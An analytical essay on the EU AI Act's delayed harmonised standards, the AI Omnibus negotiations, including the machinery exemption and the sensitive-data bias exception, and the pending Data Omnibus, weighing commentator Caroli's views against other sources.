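A draft standard normally goes out for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and then to a formal vote. To speed up work on the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the vote if the enquiry had a positive result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments would then have to wait for the next version, so companies may have to work with a first version whose problems the experts already know about.

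The first standard, EN 18286, sets out how a provider should run a quality management system, meaning its procedures for governing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal force only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

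That was still the only harmonised standard in October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development. The maker of a hiring tool can now use a harmonised standard to organise its internal procedures, but has none for showing that its human oversight is good enough.

EN 18286 took about four months from approval to legal force. At that pace, the remaining standards would need approval by the start of August 2027 to have legal force when the rules for sensitive uses begin, and much earlier to give companies time to apply them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards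 for AI* (2026). More transparency could make the standards more trustworthy but could also delay them.

Even finished standards would not satisfy critics who think the requirements themselves are too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and that Brussels only gave itself more time. That fairly describes the postponement, which left the duties in place. But if companies' problem was missing standards, they did need more time, and the delay will help them only if the standards arrive. If the standards are late again, the rules will start anyway unless Parliament and the Council amend the Act again.

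## The reopening of the Act's text and its credibility

By spring 2026 Parliament and the Council largely agreed on when the high-risk rules should start, but a dispute over which products the rules should cover nearly caused the AI Omnibus to fail.

### The dispute over industrial AI

Annex I of the Act lists product safety laws in two sections. Makers of Section A products, such as machines, toys and medical devices, must comply with both the Act and their product's own safety law. The Act does not apply directly to AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, so any AI requirements for them must come from their own sector's law. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* (2026).

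Industry's main complaint was duplication. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, defends the move in its *Q&A* (2026), objecting that makers of Section A products have to comply with two sets of rules in parallel. The German machine builders' association VDMA warned of "burdensome double regulation" and said the Act was delaying the use of AI in industry, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. A robot maker, for example, already has to assess the dangers of the whole machine, and the Act would add a risk management process for the AI inside it.

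Ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, shared the concern and asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlapped with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B.

But two laws duplicate work only where they require the same thing. Lagodinsky, the Green member of Parliament, told Soares that existing product laws had no AI-specific safeguards, so the move would actually exempt those sectors. Legislators could also reduce duplication without an exemption, and they tried to do so for the products that stayed in Section A. Raposo notes that the final law builds the Act's requirements into the product's existing conformity assessment and lets one independent body check compliance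 with both sets of requirements, though few bodies are qualified to do so.

### Caroli's objections

Caroli argued in her May 2026 article on the deal that Parliament's plan would have undermined the Act's "horizontal architecture", meaning its single set of requirements for high-risk AI in any product. Each sector's law would then have had its own AI provisions, which might not have matched. Lagodinsky pointed out that this would also hurt businesses, because a company active in several sectors would face different requirements in each. Uniform rules also have a drawback that Caroli did not discuss. Raposo argues that a standard written for every sector can work in one and be close to meaningless in another.

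Caroli also expected serious capacity problems in the standards bodies, which were still finishing the standards for the Act itself. This is her best-supported objection, since those bodies had already missed two deadlines and would have had to start separate work for each sector. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, similarly warned Soares that Parliament's own idea could delay standards in those sectors and end up deregulating them.

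The Commission would have had to write AI requirements into each sector's legislation, which Caroli thought would strain its resources. Parliament had set no date for this work. Until the Commission finished it, Caroli wrote, the sectors would be in "legal limbo".

She had given Soares an example of that limbo in April. "A chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something harmful", she said, and nobody would be able to hold the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law had AI-specific rules. Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product whether or not the AI Act applies. But the exemption would have removed the manufacturer's duty under the Act to look for such failures before selling the doll.

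The example also assumes that the doll's chatbot is high-risk. To be high-risk, it would have to count as a safety component, and toy law would have to require an independent assessment. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose malfunction endangers health or safety, so even a chatbot meant only to entertain might qualify if it gives dangerous instructions.

### How machinery left the main regime

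In April the Council refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). After talks broke down at the end of the month, negotiators agreed to move only machinery, one of twelve sectors, to Section B.

Caroli attributed the shift largely to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. She wrote that Merz personally took up industry's cause and lobbied the Commission and other governments, disregarding his coalition partners, the Social Democrats (SPD). In her account, supporters of the exemption used the week after the breakdown to win over France and Italy. She also wrote that the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes Merz's party, had "allegedly" acted on cues from Berlin.

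Other sources confirm much of this. Table.Media reports that Merz promised at the Hannover industrial fair to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. SPD lawmakers wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose such exemptions, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. The chief executives of Ericsson, SAP, Siemens and other companies also lobbied, issuing a joint warning before the final round, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The claim about the EPP's instructions rests on Caroli's word, and she hedged it. France and Italy may have needed less persuading than she implied, since both had signed the earlier request for clarity on machinery.

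Germany's public position was narrower than Parliament's. At a ministers' meeting on 30 April, State Secretary Markus Richter proposed moving the industrial rules but keeping everything else in Section A, according to Agence Europe. That is close to the final result. Seven other countries, including Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, opposed Parliament's wholesale move.

Caroli's former employer, Benifei, sits with the Socialists and Democrats, the SPD's group in the European Parliament. Her sympathies may have shaped her account of a conservative chancellor, but she was hard on the left too. She wrote that it had used its political capital on a ban on "nudifier" tools, which create fake intimate images, and had gambled that the Commission and national governments would block the sector exemptions, a gamble that nearly failed. The voting record fits her description of a trade. Parliament's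 two lead committees adopted their joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. That margin required many votes from the left.

#### What still ties machinery to the Act

The Commission must add AI safeguards to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's rules for the other product sectors start that day. In the meantime, a manufacturer can use standards written for the AI Act to show that it meets the matching requirements of the Machinery Regulation (another Taylor Wessing note, 2026). Caroli called these links "bridging standards deliverables".

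If the Commission is on time, machinery makers will face requirements comparable to those for toy makers, starting on the same date. If it is late, the limbo Caroli described will exist in one sector.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the end of automatic high-risk status for AI in machinery. The trade union federation industriAll Europe called the change one of the most alarming parts of the deal and feared for safety at work. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, adds that machinery law is not designed to address bias or worker monitoring. The Act still covers part of that concern, because Annex III separately lists AI used to monitor and evaluate employees.

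The final law also narrows the term "safety component" for all the product sectors, a change Caroli's article does not mention. The term now excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, quality control or better performance, but it still covers AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. EDRi fears that providers will describe risky systems as efficiency tools, much as Caroli had feared they would misuse the "intended purpose" test.

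### The other amendments

Caroli reacted to several of the changes on the day the Commission proposed them, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (Caroli, 2025). She was harsher about some of them then than she was in May 2026.

The clearest difference concerns sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. A company checking whether its hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group may need to know applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. The AI Omnibus extends this exception to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk.

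In November Caroli called this extension "particularly dangerous" because it made massive collection of protected data possible. She recalled that the Commission had tried until January 2024 to have the original Act describe the exception as an additional legal basis for using such data, and that Parliament had refused. In May she reported, without objecting, that legislators across the board now considered reducing bias a public interest comparable to data protection.

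Changes to the text may partly explain the softer tone. Barczentewicz (2026) points out in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the final version allows such processing only where it is "strictly necessary". But it still covers AI systems at every level of risk, which is what had alarmed her.

She also disliked the Commission's plan for AI literacy. The Act required companies to make sure that staff understand the AI they use, and the Commission wanted instead to require itself and national governments to encourage literacy. Caroli found the message more worrying than the practical effect. The final law still requires companies to take measures, and in May she described this requirement as closer to a duty to make an effort than a duty to achieve a result.

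Caroli's November forecast about registration was accurate. A provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, but the provider must still register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, and Caroli predicted a "massive backlash". Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, though EDRi notes that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption.

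Parliament and the Council added the nudifier ban themselves, after X's chatbot Grok generated sexual deepfakes on a huge scale. Caroli noted that other EU and national laws already covered part of the problem. In April she criticised the Council for wanting the ban to apply only from about February 2027, which she said would mean "almost one year of harm". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Raposo, who faults most of the AI Omnibus, calls the ban a good rule that closes a real gap. EDRi accepts that the harm is severe but says that legislators rushed the wording and that it could restrict consensual adult material.

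### Success, rollback or missed opportunity

Caroli called the process "a qualified success" because the negotiators had met the August deadline and had kept the changes "relatively targeted". She thought the text simplified the Act somewhat while leaving the core requirements "substantively unchanged", and judged the outcome "reasonably balanced, all things considered".

EDRi and its allies urged Parliament to reject the same text, calling it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". They thought the Commission should never have proposed it. They agreed with Caroli on several facts, including that the wider product exemption had failed. Their verdict differs mainly because they compared the result with the original Act, while Caroli compared it with what Parliament had wanted and with the risk of having no deal by August. Lagodinsky, who had attacked the sector exemptions, ended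 up nearer to Caroli. "I do not belong to those who say this is a catastrophe", he said in *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* (Kiorri, 2026).

The software industry thought the AI Omnibus simplified too little. In *Europe's AI Omnibus*, BSA, a trade group for software companies, praised the Commission's proposal but complained in April that Parliament and the Council had diluted it, for example by restoring the registration duty and tightening the limits on using sensitive data. After the deal, the law firm Linklaters described the original simplifications as modest and the final ones as weaker still in *Omnibus agreement*, although it welcomed the delay and the machinery change.

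Caroli had partly agreed with this assessment. In November she wrote that, apart from the data provision, the amendments did not seem to reduce companies' burden substantially. But she did not want deeper cuts, so a modest result was easier for her to accept.

The changes are still only "relatively targeted", to use Caroli's phrase. The delay was the kind of narrow change she had foreseen in 2024, but a new prohibition, an exemption for a whole sector and a wider exception for sensitive data go well beyond that.

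### Changing a law before it applies

Caroli was most direct about the EU's credibility in November 2025, when she called it an "oddity" to simplify a law that applied only in part, "already assuming it won't work", a little over a year after EU leaders had celebrated it. The Commission described its amendments as technical and said they would help to implement rules "already agreed at political level". Caroli answered that some of those rules came from delicate political negotiation, and that reopening them meant dismissing that agreement. She also discussed the proposal in podcasts for Bracy in December 2025 and William Fry in March 2026, but neither publisher released a transcript.

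Caroli and Uuk argued in July 2025 that late changes penalise companies that prepared, but they were writing about general-purpose models. The objection applies less strongly to most high-risk systems, because a company that got ready for August 2026 can use most of that work in December 2027, though it has lost its head start over competitors that waited. Machinery makers have more reason to complain, since some may have prepared for requirements that no longer apply to them directly.

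EDRi argues more broadly that reopening the Act invites further demands. It says that if powerful companies can change a law before it applies, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". Lagodinsky likewise told Kiorri that legislators "cannot constantly reopen" the process and take shortcuts. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP asked whether the deal had settled the rules for companies and traced some of the trouble to the rushed negotiations on the original Act.

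The negotiations provide some evidence for EDRi's argument. The Commission had not proposed to exempt machinery, let alone all twelve sectors, but once the text was open Parliament could ask for both. The left also used the reopening to add the nudifier ban, so it did not serve industry alone. The evidence that the deal has encouraged demands elsewhere is weaker, since the Commission had proposed both the Data Omnibus and the change for medical devices in 2025, months before the deal.

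The main reply is that rules nobody can properly follow or enforce do more damage. Raposo doubts that rules too complex or uncertain to apply consistently protect fundamental rights better, and says such rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to cope. DIGITALEUROPE argued in February that changing the dates first was the way to get a framework authorities could enforce. This is a good argument for the delay, but it does not justify the machinery exemption, because missing standards were a problem in every sector. Raposo does not defend the AI Omnibus either, which she thinks left the Act's design flaws in place.

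The EU could have dealt with the two questions separately. In November 2025 Caroli described a "quick fix" that would have amended only the article containing the dates, and thought it could pass in as little as a couple of months. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the dates handled separately, but to gain time for deeper changes. Caroli's version would have answered the complaint about unworkable deadlines without giving anyone a deadline to bargain with. Her proposal also shows that by then she saw a postponement as worth securing, whatever she thought of the rest of the package.

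She blamed the problem partly on the standards bodies but more on governments' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities, because the Act legally depends on those authorities but not on the standards. On that view, some of the governments that voted to postpone the rules had helped make the delay necessary, which hurts the EU's credibility even if the decision was right.

### The Data Omnibus

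Caroli predicted at the end of her May article that the AI Omnibus was "only a precursor" to the more consequential Data Omnibus. She singled out two of the Commission's proposals. One would narrow the definition of personal data, and so the GDPR's reach. The other would recognise AI training as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. She expected slower negotiations because no deadline was approaching, and thought the result could be "far more disruptive", given Parliament's sympathy for industry and Germany's concern for its struggling companies.

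National governments have since resisted the first of these changes. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted whether data counts as personal to depend on whether the particular organisation holding it could realistically identify someone.

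The Council has been less restrictive about AI training. According to Barczentewicz, a May draft removed the separate article on legitimate interest but moved much of its content into a recital. The draft also removed people's unconditional right to object, which the Commission had offered as a safeguard. White reports that the October position clarifies the legal ground for training and allows some use of sensitive data, with safeguards. The German journalist Tomas Rudl summed up the position as more AI training and less data protection in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

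Parliament had not agreed its position by then, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. Two committees share the work. Aura Salla of the EPP leads for one, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, who has been openly sceptical of the proposal, leads for the other. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb.

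Caroli was therefore right about the slower pace, but the Council has rejected one of the two changes she emphasised and softened the other. Parliament could still try to restore both. In the AI Omnibus, Parliament pushed for the widest exemptions, and the Council gave way on machinery within two weeks of refusing.
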